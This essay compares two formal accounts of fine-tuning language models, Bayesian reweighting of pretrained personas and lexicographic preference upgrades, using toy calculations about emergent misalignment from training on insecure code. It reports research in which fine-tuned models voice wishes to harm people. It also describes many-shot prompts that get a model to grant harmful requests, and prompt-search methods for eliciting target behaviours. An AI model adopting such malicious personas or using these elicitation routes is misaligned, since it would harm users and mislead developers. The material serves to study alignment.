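# Fine-tuning language models: reweighting pretrained personas or upgrading a preference order

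## What are the two pictures of fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned to predict text. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers fine-tune because a raw text predictor makes a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

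There are at least two formal descriptions of what fine-tuning does to a model. In one, it shifts probability among characters the model can already write as. In another, which comes from the logic of preference, an instruction reorders a ranking of possibilities. The choice between them matters most when a developer trains a model on a narrow task and its behaviour changes elsewhere.

### How developers train a language model

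In pretraining, the first phase, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, and at each point the model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of a word). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strengths of the connections in its neural network, so that the token that came next becomes slightly more probable. This phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a base model, also called a pretrained model. Predicting text well takes considerable ability. For example, a model needs some grasp of multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28.

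Fine-tuning covers every phase after pretraining that changes the model's parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with example responses, and training makes those responses more probable. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but developers use much less text and choose it more deliberately.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses instead of learning from examples. A scorer gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The scores may reflect human preferences between responses or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Rewards can act only on responses the model writes at least occasionally, whereas a supervised example can show it a response it would almost never have written. This is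 why people argue over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings out ones the model already has.

### A model that can write as many characters

A model has to take account of who is writing to predict text well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story that a base model continued. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David is torn between friendship and ambition, then writes a lukewarm reference. To produce that passage, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Predicting a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum also takes some representation of what the people involved want and know.

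A persona, in this sense, is a character or type of author whose responses the pretrained model can simulate. It will even play a rudimentary assistant if the prompt looks like a dialogue with one. Marks and colleagues propose that fine-tuning refines one such character, the Assistant. They call this the persona selection model and credit the underlying idea to earlier writers.

A short formula makes the idea exact. Write x for the prompt, y for a response and z for a persona:

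p(y | x) = Σ_z w(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The left side is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. On the right, w(z | x) is the probability that persona z produced the response, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that this persona would respond with y. The sum runs over all personas. One can think of the model as first drawing a persona and then writing as that persona. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, with an integral in place of the sum, and explains why pretraining should lead to it. A corpus contains the words of many speakers in many states of mind, but no labels for those states. Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the corpus, so if the corpus is a mixture of speakers, the best predictor of it behaves as a mixture too.

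The formula has two kinds of terms. The persona weights w(z | x) determine who is likely to be writing, and the components p(y | x, z) determine how each persona writes. Reweighting changes the persona weights but leaves the components unchanged. (These weights are probabilities. Engineers also call the network's connection strengths "weights", but "parameters" is clearer.) *R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, calling the two parts persona selection and persona realization. It adds that the distinction is functional, so the network need not have separate modules for choosing the persona and writing the text.

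*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) states conditions under which an equation of this form holds exactly. The training sequences must come from a two-step process that first draws a hidden source from a fixed distribution and then generates the sequence from it. The model must also have unlimited data and capacity and be optimised perfectly. Real training falls short of these conditions, so the formula is at best an approximation for a real language model.

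In another sense the formula is too easy to satisfy, because any probability distribution can be written as a weighted sum of other distributions in endlessly many ways. The formula makes predictions only if we also assume that the components are recognisable kinds of author and that they stay fixed while their weights change.

Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests in a consistent voice, makes the personality part of z largely independent of the prompt. Given three pages of a sailor's letters, a base model will continue in the sailor's voice, whereas the tuned model keeps more of its own. They compared seven base models with their tuned versions on five collections of dialogue. The base models predicted human utterances about as well as their own output, while the tuned models predicted their own output very well and human utterances much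 less well. Concentrating the weights on a single persona would produce this gap, but so would changing the components, because the comparison measures only the total p(y | x).

### A ranking that instructions rearrange

The rival picture begins with a set of possibilities, which logicians call worlds, and a relation that orders them from worse to better. It needs no probabilities. An instruction changes the order but not the possibilities. Van Benthem and Liu (2004), in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, developed this approach for commands ("See to it that φ!", where φ is any proposition) and for suggestions. In their example of a suggestion, someone is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home until a friend suggests the trip. Accepting the suggestion removes any preference for staying at home. A more forceful change, the lexicographic upgrade, ranks every possibility that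 satisfies the instruction above every one that does not. Van Benthem (2008), in *For Better or for Worse*, points out that the same structures can model belief revision if we read "better" as "more plausible".

Logicians developed preference upgrade to model commands, suggestions and changes of belief. Applying it to fine-tuning requires deciding what the possibilities are and what the ranking represents. A natural choice is to rank responses, or whole patterns of behaviour, by how readily the model produces them, and to treat a round of training as the instruction that changes the ranking. The logic doesn't require this interpretation. Van Benthem makes the general point that a formal relation is only a mathematical object until some scenario connects it to reality.

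Two observations still give the transfer some support. A rule such as "never help with malware" reads more like an instruction than a clue about an author. And a human rater who picks the better of two responses ranks them without saying how much better one is.

### Three personas and a security hole

We can compare the two pictures using a simplified version of a real experiment, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) summarises. Researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to many questions unrelated to code, a result called emergent misalignment. On the persona account, this happens because someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than most to be malicious, and the training shifts the model towards that sort of author.

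Suppose, then, that a pretrained model has only three personas. The numbers are stipulations, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Persona | Prior weight | Chance of inserting an unrequested vulnerability | Chance of voicing a wish to harm people when asked something unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper (H) | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Careless coder (C) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Malicious coder (M) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

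Before fine-tuning, the chance that a piece of code contains an unrequested vulnerability is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.097. The careless coder accounts for slightly more than half of that because it is five times as likely as the malicious coder to be writing. On an unrelated question, only the malicious coder ever expresses a wish to harm people, so the chance of such an answer is 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025.

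The calculation assumes that the same weights apply whether the user asks for code or for a dinner recipe. In a real model, the weights w(z | x) can vary with the prompt. But training on code can affect answers on other topics only if some of the change in the weights carries over. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets out a version in which the model uses a single variable, across all domains, for the kind of author it is imitating, so changing that variable in one domain changes the model's answers in the others.

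The case also shows why weights and components need separate names. Training on insecure code could raise the vulnerability rate from 0.097 to 0.244 in two ways. Reweighting could lower H to 0.40 and raise C to 0.40 and M to 0.20. Or the weights could stay the same while H, the careful helper, gets worse and inserts a vulnerability 22% of the time instead of 1%. The two models would write equally insecure code, but on unrelated questions the reweighted model's answers would express a wish to harm people 10% of the time, while the other model's rate would stay at 2.5%. A developer who tested only the code could not tell which change training had made.

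Costa and Vicente roughly separated the two cases by holding the persona fixed and checking whether its behaviour changed. They asked models to answer a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas, ten times per item, before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. If the training had only moved weight towards a darker default character, a persona named in the prompt should have answered much as before, but its answers changed. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of answers at the two ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Across four families of models, the consistency of a persona's repeated answers fell by 75% on average.

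These figures should be discounted somewhat, because fine-tuning on secure code, the harmless control, also reduced consistency by 60% and raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48%. A role in a prompt also doesn't fully determine the persona, so extra weight on a harsher character could affect every role and make the answers both more extreme and less consistent. Costa and Vicente also found that in Qwen3, the one model whose internals they examined, representations of different personas spread over fewer dimensions after training on insecure code, which is harder to explain by reweighting alone. Fine-tuning probably changes the personas themselves as well as their weights, which would make pure reweighting an idealisation whose accuracy has to be measured case by case.

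### Where the pictures part

The clearest difference between the two pictures is that only reweighting includes the sizes of the weights. Ranked by weight, the three personas are in the order H, C, M. The order would be the same with weights of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, but a model with those weights voices a wish to harm people in 15.5% of its unrelated answers, compared with 2.5% for the first model. A ranking alone can't distinguish the two models, and anyone deciding whether a model is fit for release will want to tell them apart. This leaves open whether the effects of training depend on the sizes or only on the ranks.

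The pictures also differ on whether the order of training stages affects the final model. Stages can conflict, as when one round rewards caution and the next rewards compliance. If each round multiplies the persona weights by fixed factors, the final weights are the same whichever round comes first. If each round moves whatever it favours to the top of the preference order, the last round's preference ranks above the earlier ones. Van Benthem and Liu themselves think this gives too much weight to the latest input in many cases.

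Neither reweighting nor re-ranking can add a new response. If none of the three personas ever produces a certain response, no change of weights will make the model produce it. Re-ranking can move a possibility from the bottom of the list to the top in one step, which reweighting can do only by an enormous factor, but the possibility must already be on the list. Marks and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can teach new things, such as the special syntax Anthropic's models use to call software tools, which no persona from pretraining knows. When a fine-tuned model does something its base model never seemed to do, the training may have built a new component, altered an old one, or found one that was already there with a tiny weight.

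## How does a lexicographic upgrade change a preference order?

In the models of van Benthem and Liu, each world comes with a record of which basic facts hold there, and s ≤ t means that world t is at least as good as world s. They ask only two things of this relation. Every world has to be at least as good as itself, and the comparisons have to chain together: if t is at least as good as s, and u is at least as good as t, then u is at least as good as s. (The full system also tracks what each agent knows, which ranking personas doesn't require.)

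A preference order may have no link between two worlds, which means the person has no way to compare them. This differs from indifference, where there is a link in each direction.

In the insecure-code example, the worlds are the careful helper H, the careless coder C and the malicious coder M. Ranking them by weight gives M ≤ C ≤ H. Apart from the link from each persona to itself, the links are M to C, C to H and M to H. Let φ be "writes insecure code unasked", which is true of C and M. Because φ must be either true or false of each world, it counts as false of H, although even H inserted an unrequested vulnerability 1% of the time.

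The gentlest change van Benthem and Liu consider is the suggestion, which deletes every link from a φ-world to a ¬φ-world (a world where φ is false) and adds nothing. This works well in the trip example, because the indifferent person keeps only the link that points to the trip. It works less well for the personas, because it deletes both links into H and leaves only the link from M to C. H, the careful helper, is now incomparable with the other two, so it no longer ranks above them, but they don't rank above it either. To put them above H, a command has to add links as well as delete them.

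### Putting a whole class first

The lexicographic upgrade, written ⇑φ, does both. If R is the old relation, the new one is

(?φ ; R ; ?φ) ∪ (?¬φ ; R ; ?¬φ) ∪ (?¬φ ; ⊤ ; ?φ)

This formula defines which worlds have links to which others. The test ?φ passes only at worlds where φ is true, the semicolon means "and then", ∪ means "or", and ⊤ links every world to every world. So the upgrade keeps old links between two φ-worlds and between two ¬φ-worlds. It also links every ¬φ-world to every φ-world, whether or not they were linked before. It removes any old links from φ-worlds to ¬φ-worlds, because no part of the formula includes them.

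The upgrade changes the order of the personas, from best to worst, from H, C, M to C, M, H. It keeps the link from M to C and reverses the links from C to H and from M to H.

Repeating the upgrade changes nothing, because every φ-world already ranks above every ¬φ-world and the operation preserves the order within each group. M therefore stays below C, even though it inserts vulnerabilities four times as often, because both satisfy φ and the operation uses no other information about them. To put M first, the developer would need a narrower proposition that is true only of M, such as "inserts vulnerabilities most of the time".

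The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use later letters only to break ties. Here the truth of φ acts as the first letter. Van Benthem and Liu credit the idea to Nayak, who suggested it in 1994 for belief revision, the study of how a reasoner should change beliefs when new information conflicts with them. In *Dynamic logic for belief revision* (2007), van Benthem compares the upgrade to a social revolution in which an underclass becomes the upper class.

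He also describes a milder policy that moves only the best φ-worlds to the top and leaves the rest in their existing order. On the personas this gives C, H, M. Both policies rank the careless coder first, so a test that only ever brought out the top persona couldn't distinguish them. If a prompt excluded the careless coder, the next choice would be the careful helper under the milder policy and the malicious coder under the lexicographic one. Rott, who also works on belief revision, criticizes both policies. He argues that an agent following the milder policy accepts new information so weakly that the first contradiction dislodges it, while an agent following the lexicographic policy accepts it too firmly.

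Both policies keep every world in the model. H falls to the bottom, but a later upgrade with ¬φ would return it to the top. In the logic of public announcements, by contrast, learning a fact for certain eliminates every world where it is false, and van Benthem points out that this cannot be undone. Demotion fits fine-tuning better than elimination does, since developers can often train a behaviour back in after training it out.

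The worked example also shows a weakness of the ranking, which is that it doesn't determine how often lower-ranked personas speak. If only the top-ranked persona speaks, the upgraded model writes careless code but never voices a wish to harm people, because C never does. But the models in the real experiment did give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The ranking is consistent with that result only if lower-ranked personas sometimes speak too.

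### The reduction axiom

To reason about upgrades, van Benthem and Liu use a formal language with a few special operators. The formula ⟨≤⟩ψ holds at a world if some world at least as good as it satisfies ψ. Eψ holds if any world in the model satisfies ψ. And ⟨⇑φ⟩ψ holds at a world if ψ would be true there after the upgrade. The difficult case combines the first and the last, because it asks what the *new* order puts at least as high as the present world. The reduction axiom answers this using only the old order:

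⟨⇑φ⟩⟨≤⟩ψ ↔ (φ ∧ ⟨≤⟩(φ ∧ ⟨⇑φ⟩ψ)) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ⟨≤⟩(¬φ ∧ ⟨⇑φ⟩ψ)) ∨ (¬φ ∧ E(φ ∧ ⟨⇑φ⟩ψ))

The left side means that, after the upgrade, some world at least as good as this one satisfies ψ. According to the right side, this can come about in three ways:

- This is a φ-world, and the old order already had a φ-world at least as good where ψ will hold.
- This is a ¬φ-world, and the old order already had a ¬φ-world at least as good where ψ will hold.
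- This is a ¬φ-world, and there is a φ-world anywhere in the model where ψ will hold. Its old rank is irrelevant, because the upgrade lifts every φ-world above this one.

The clauses refer to where ψ *will* hold because ψ may itself be a statement about the ranking, and the upgrade can change whether such a statement is true.

Let ψ be "sometimes voices a wish to harm people", which is true only of M and doesn't depend on the ranking. Before the upgrade, ⟨≤⟩ψ is false at H, since only H itself is at least as good as H. After the upgrade it is true by the last clause, because H is a ¬φ-world and M is a φ-world satisfying ψ. At C only the first clause could apply, and it fails because the only φ-world at least as good as C is C itself, where ψ is false. The axiom thus correctly ranks the malicious coder above the careful helper but not above the careless coder, without anyone having to draw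 the new ranking.

The axiom also follows mechanically from the definition of the upgrade. Each part of the recipe turns into one clause, so "test φ, follow an old link, test φ" becomes "φ, and some world at least as good satisfies φ and …". Van Benthem and Liu show that the same translation works for any change of order that one can define with tests, existing links, "and then" and "or". (In a 2008 survey van Benthem prints the last clause without its inner φ. That must be a slip, since it would make every world in the model at least as good as any ¬φ-world.)

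The remaining axioms are easier. An upgrade doesn't change basic facts, so we can delete the operator ⟨⇑φ⟩ in front of a basic fact. In front of "not", "and" or E, we can move it inside. Starting with the innermost upgrade and working outwards, we apply the axioms to move each operator past one symbol at a time until it reaches the basic facts and disappears. The result is an equivalent formula about the original order, with no upgrades.

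A logic is complete if every formula that holds in all its models has a proof. The logic of the unchanged order is complete, and every formula about upgrades reduces to a formula of that logic, so the logic with upgrades is complete as well. A logic is decidable if a mechanical procedure can settle, for any formula, whether it holds in all models. The logic with upgrades is also decidable, because its formulas can be translated into the simpler language and checked with the procedure for that language. The translation can take a lot of computation. For the logic of public announcements, van Benthem notes that it may make formulas exponentially longer.

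He describes this feature as pre-encoding, meaning that the present model already contains the information about what will hold after the change. Anyone who knew a language model's current ranking, and knew that training worked as an upgrade, could derive the results of an instruction before the training run. But a developer rarely knows either.

### The case for applying it to training

A lexicographic upgrade is attractive partly because the new preference order can be derived exactly. It also suits fine-tuning because much of the data consists of raters' comparisons, which rank responses without measuring how much better one is than another.

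However, raters' comparisons don't fully justify a lexicographic upgrade. A rater normally compares two answers to the same prompt, with everything else held as equal as possible. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built his logic of preference around comparisons of this kind. In van Benthem's account of it, preferring φ with A held fixed means preferring φ among the worlds where A is true and, separately, among those where A is false, without comparing worlds across the two groups. A lexicographic upgrade ranks every φ-world above every ¬φ-world, even across those groups. For example, it would rank a polite but inaccurate answer above a blunt but accurate one, though the raters may only have chosen the politer of two equally accurate answers.

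The better argument comes from the rules that developers write down. Many everyday rankings start from a list of criteria. Someone buying a car might care first about price, then safety, then comfort. To compare two cars, the buyer goes down the list to the first criterion that only one of them meets, and prefers that car. Van Benthem reports a result by Liu that putting φ at the front of such a list changes the ranking in exactly the same way as the upgrade ⇑φ.

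For example, if the personas are ranked first by "writes secure code" and then by "means well", the order is H, C, M, because H meets both criteria, C only the second and M neither. Adding "writes insecure code unasked" to the front of the list moves C and M above H. "Means well" still ranks C above M, so the order is C, M, H, as before.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains an order of this sort. According to an earlier version (OpenAI, 2025), broad goals can't determine what to do in complex cases where they conflict, so the Spec assigns levels of authority to instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes these levels. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules at the top. Below these are defaults, some of which give way only to an explicit instruction, while others, such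 as tone, can shift with the context. A hard rule takes precedence over a user's request for help making a bomb, while a user's request to be roasted takes precedence over the Spec's weaker default against abuse.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept the hierarchy, in which, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within whatever is left. Some of the new examples set absolute rules. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model booking a business trip under an agreed cap of $4,000 must not exceed it, even when doing so would serve the user's interests.

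Within a level, though, the Spec relies on the model's judgement. OpenAI's guidance on side effects lists considerations, such as avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions proportionate, and tells the model to balance them against finishing the task quickly and well. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the five values often conflict and that the document is necessarily about trade-offs. A lexicographic order rules out trade-offs, because no amount of a lower criterion can make up for failing a higher one, so the Spec is lexicographic only between levels.

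Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models fits the logic less well because it emphasizes character and virtue, and a character is hard to turn into a list of propositions ranked by priority. Thezvi contrasts this emphasis with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the gap.

Even for OpenAI's rules, most edits aren't lexicographic upgrades. Van Benthem describes four ways to edit a priority list: put a new criterion first, put it last, insert it in between, or rearrange the existing ones. Only the first is a lexicographic upgrade, ⇑φ. In October, OpenAI rearranged its list by moving the control of side effects from the highest level of authority to the level that users can override. A new default about tone would be added near the bottom.

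A more serious objection is that these documents describe the behaviour developers want, not how training changes a model. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", and says that a model may learn to give the right outputs for unintended reasons. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. A strict ranking in these documents is therefore weak evidence of how training changes a model, though it is good evidence of what developers want. Training on a strictly ranked rule might still give a model only a strong tendency to follow it.

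Numerical rewards also make a strict order difficult to use. To follow one in reinforcement learning, a developer would maximise the first reward and use the second only to choose among models that tie on the first. Exact ties almost never happen with finely graded scores, so the second reward would hardly ever matter. Strict priority makes more sense for yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a response broke a hard rule, than for graded ones such as helpfulness.

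### Adding points instead of rearranging ranks

As a remedy for the upgrade's excessive weight on the latest instruction, van Benthem and Liu suggest ranking instructions by the authority of whoever issued them, and counting violations among instructions of equal rank. OpenAI's levels of authority follow the first half of that suggestion. But the problem can return inside a level: according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, later instructions there beat earlier ones once explicit instructions have beaten implicit ones. (How conflicting upgrades behave in sequence is a topic of its own.)

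The other limit they concede is that a ranking doesn't record how strong a preference is. The longer 2005 version of van Benthem and Liu's paper shows this with a more general way of changing preferences, called product update, which combines a model of the situation with a model of an event. Worlds and events are each ranked, and one combination of world and event is at least as good as another only if both its world and its event are at least as good. Someone might hugely prefer world s to world t but only slightly prefer event v to event u. Surely they should still prefer s with u to t with v. But the rule makes the two combinations incomparable, because one has the better world and the other has the better event, and the rule doesn't take into account how much better each is.

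The proposed remedy is utility update, which gives each world and each event a number called its utility. After an event, a world's new utility is its old utility plus the utility of the event that happened there. The simplest way to promote φ uses two events. "Register φ" has utility 1 and occurs at φ-worlds, while "register ¬φ" has utility 0 and occurs at the others. Every φ-world therefore gains 1 point, and a stronger command adds more. This resembles an automatic check in reinforcement learning that awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

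Suppose H starts with 4 points, C with 3 and M with 0. The numbers are again stipulations.

| Updates with φ, each worth 1 point | H | C | M | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | H, C, M |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | H and C tie, then M |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | C, H, M |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | C, then H and M tie |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 | C, M, H |

Five small updates, or a single update worth 5 points, produce the same order as one lexicographic upgrade. Repetition now makes a difference, which seems closer to training, where a few examples usually have less effect than thousands. M still never passes C, because both gain the same number of points each time. M could pass C if the event gave it more points than C, but the two-event version doesn't allow that.

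The intermediate rows also show that rankings alone can't predict the effect of adding utility to a world, because they omit how far apart the worlds are. Van Benthem and Liu compare two models, one where the worlds have utilities of 2 and 0 and another where they have 2 and 1. The rankings are identical, but adding a point to the lower world leaves it lower in the first model and makes the two worlds equal in the second.

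Utility update can't straightforwardly replace relational upgrade either. Whatever fixed bonus a developer gives φ-worlds, there could be a model in which some ¬φ-world's utility exceeds some φ-world's by at least that much, so the bonus wouldn't rank every φ-world above every ¬φ-world. A lexicographic upgrade does so however large the difference. Van Benthem and Liu leave open whether a subtler translation connects the two systems, and suggest that the systems may simply express different intuitions.

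Utility update keeps the logical advantages. It has a complete set of axioms, and the only new one reverses the addition, so a world has utility 8 after an event worth 1 if and only if it had utility 7 before. But utilities aren't probabilities, so a score of 8 for C and 5 for M doesn't determine how often the malicious coder will answer a user. Van Benthem acknowledged in 2008 that these preference logics didn't yet have anything that played the role of expected value, which weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability.

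## How would Bayesian conditioning reweight personas?

Persona weights are probabilities, so they determine how often the malicious coder answers a user, and Bayes' rule can update them. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. For a language model, the evidence would be a training example, and the hypotheses would be about what kind of character produced it.

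Marks and colleagues describe their persona selection model in Bayesian terms. Pretraining gives the language model a distribution over personas, including hypotheses about the Assistant, for example that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each fine-tuning example pairs a prompt x with a response y. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer x with y gain weight, and those on which it would answer differently lose weight. The result is a new distribution over possible Assistants, so behaviour still depends on chance and on the conversation so far. One can then predict the fine-tuned model's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

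Marks and colleagues credit versions of this idea to Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who both published in 2022, and to later work by Evan Hubinger, Murray Shanahan, Steven Byrnes and the blogger nostalgebraist.

Their own version allows that a model may drop out of character or play the Assistant badly, and that something other than the Assistant may drive part of its behaviour. It also does not require a single consistent Assistant. A long prompt full of examples in which the Assistant grants harmful requests can get the model to grant the next one because, on this account, the examples are overwhelming evidence about what the Assistant in that conversation is like.

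### Two samples of insecure code

Suppose the three-persona model trains on one piece of code with an unrequested vulnerability. The likelihood of this sample is 0.01 under the careful helper H, 0.20 under the careless coder C and 0.80 under the malicious coder M. Multiplying these by the prior weights gives 0.007, 0.050 and 0.040. Dividing each by their total, the 0.097 calculated earlier, gives new weights of about 0.07, 0.52 and 0.41. These become the prior weights for the next sample.

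| Insecure samples | H | C | M | Chance that the next code is insecure | Chance of a harmful wish on an unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 43% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 66% | 38% |
| 3 | under 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 76% | 46% |

M overtakes C on the second sample. No number of lexicographic upgrades by φ ("writes insecure code unasked") could achieve this, because unlike Bayes' rule, they don't account for how often each persona inserts vulnerabilities.

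A persona gains weight exactly when its likelihood is above the current average. C's likelihood of 0.20 is above the initial average of 0.097 but below the average of 0.43 after the first sample, so C gains weight and then loses it. One commenter on Marks and colleagues' post suggests thinking about fine-tuning in terms of how many bits of evidence it would take to make a theory credible to the model. Here each sample multiplies the odds of M against C by four, which is two bits. M starts five to one behind C, or about 2.3 bits, so it needs two samples to overtake C.

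The likelihoods depend on the prompt as well as the response. If a teacher asks for insecure code to show a class, all three personas might be equally likely to supply it. The likelihoods then cancel and the weights don't change, even though the model has trained on the same code.

Another commenter objected that the persona account could have explained the opposite result equally well. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed well-meaning after the training would also have seemed to confirm the account. In the table, C is still ahead of M after one sample, which supports the point about base rates, but M's weight has risen eightfold. The author replied that the rise over the original model is what counts, and that even the misaligned models rarely behave maliciously. The two also disagreed about the likelihoods.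 The author estimated that about a sixth of the training examples give every user full access to a file without being asked, while the commenter thought real programmers do that quite often to make errors go away.

The reply seems right about the direction of the change. Harmful answers should become more common as long as malicious coders insert such vulnerabilities more often than the average author does. The size of the change is unknown because nobody has measured the prior weights or the likelihoods in a real model.

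### Is fine-tuning literally conditioning?

Marks and colleagues distinguish their model from a stricter one, which they call the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view. On that view, the fine-tuned network is still purely a predictor of text. It has the same hypotheses as before about who might be writing and in what setting, and training has changed only their probabilities. Marks and colleagues judge this view "somewhat too strong" for the evidence.

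One of their reasons is an experiment in which a user's message offers the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and the effect held across many variants. Its base model typically gave the two results about equal chances. Learning about the Assistant's character shouldn't change the odds anyone gives for a coin that somebody else is tossing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, which would change its behaviour but would hardly be an inference. They also point to internal features that appear only after fine-tuning.

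Bayes' rule also shifts probability too quickly in the toy model. After ten insecure samples, M would be over 200,000 times as probable as C, and harmful wishes would appear in 50% of unrelated answers, the most this model allows. Fine-tuning datasets usually contain far more than ten examples, yet broad malice remains rare in the real models. Perhaps malicious personas seldom show their malice. Otherwise, each example must count for much less than a full piece of evidence. We could raise every likelihood to the power 0.1, so that ten samples count as one, but Bayes' rule contains no such exponent. In training, the closest equivalents are settings that developers choose, such as the size of each parameter change.

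*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a result that is also hard to reconcile with the strict view. It describes supervised fine-tuning of five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, towards an unsafe persona. The rate at which a model showed the persona on prompts like the training ones often predicted its rate on other prompts, and the two rates lay on a straight line after a standard transformation (the probit). This resembles the last two columns of the table, where each rate of insecure code corresponds to one rate of harmful wishes. But the line was steeper when training changed only early layers than when it changed only later ones. A likelihood depends on what the text contains and not on which parameters can change, so conditioning alone can't explain the difference.

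Training data can also change the Assistant without containing any of its responses. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistants took on traits from characters they resembled. The stories give no direct evidence about how the Assistant would answer a prompt. To treat this as conditioning, we would have to assume that the Assistant probably shares other traits with people it resembles, which is plausible but goes beyond the rule as stated.

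### Changing the weights with a prompt

Prompts are a cleaner case than training because they don't change the model's parameters. Baker and colleagues use this in Posterior Prefix Tuning, a method that searches for the prompt most likely to bring out a given behaviour. Safety testers would like to find such prompts for harmful behaviour, because there are too many prompts to try them all. The experiments used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on sequences of 0s and 1s. The hidden sources of the sequences stand in for personas.

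The method first has the transformer write 5,000 sequences of 2,000 symbols each, with no prompt. The symbol counts in each sequence show roughly which source it came from, so the sequences together give a sample of the prior. The method then calculates how well each source would score on the desired behaviour. Next, it adjusts the prompt's composition, represented as a set of frequencies, so that conditioning on the prompt moves weight towards high-scoring sources. Finally, it converts the frequencies into a string of 0s and 1s. The transformer runs only in the first step, and the same sample can be reused for any number of target behaviours.

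Baker and colleagues compared Posterior Prefix Tuning with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a standard method that alters the prompt symbol by symbol and has to run the transformer every time. In one test, the target was a source that repeats its previous symbol 90% of the time. The score was the average log-probability this source would give to the transformer's four-symbol continuations, so scores nearer zero are better. With 50-symbol prompts, Posterior Prefix Tuning scored −0.53 and Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored −1.72. With six-symbol prompts, the scores were −1.17 and −2.19.

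The results were different when the task was to produce correctly nested brackets. With 50-symbol prompts, the standard method succeeded 61% of the time, while no version of the new method got much above 2%. With six-symbol prompts, however, one version of the new method found the best of all 64 possible prompts in every run.

Reweighting personas is sometimes enough to control behaviour in these models. But the method changes no parameters, so its successes are evidence about prompting and only weak evidence about fine-tuning.

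### A reward in place of evidence

Reinforcement learning needs a separate treatment, because a reward is a score and not a sample of anyone's writing. Developers have often combined the reward with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. Write π0(y) for the probability that the reference model gives response y, π(y) for the trained model's probability and r(y) for the reward. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

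J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β D(π ‖ π0), where D(π ‖ π0) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π0(y)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving away. The best possible model is

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

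To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π0(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective makes the terms with π0 cancel and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative. So J is largest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π*.

Suppose a badly designed reward gives 1 point for code with a vulnerability and 0 for code without one, and β is 0.5. The optimum multiplies the probability of each insecure response by e², about 7.4, and then normalises. The rate of insecure code rises from 9.7% to 44%.

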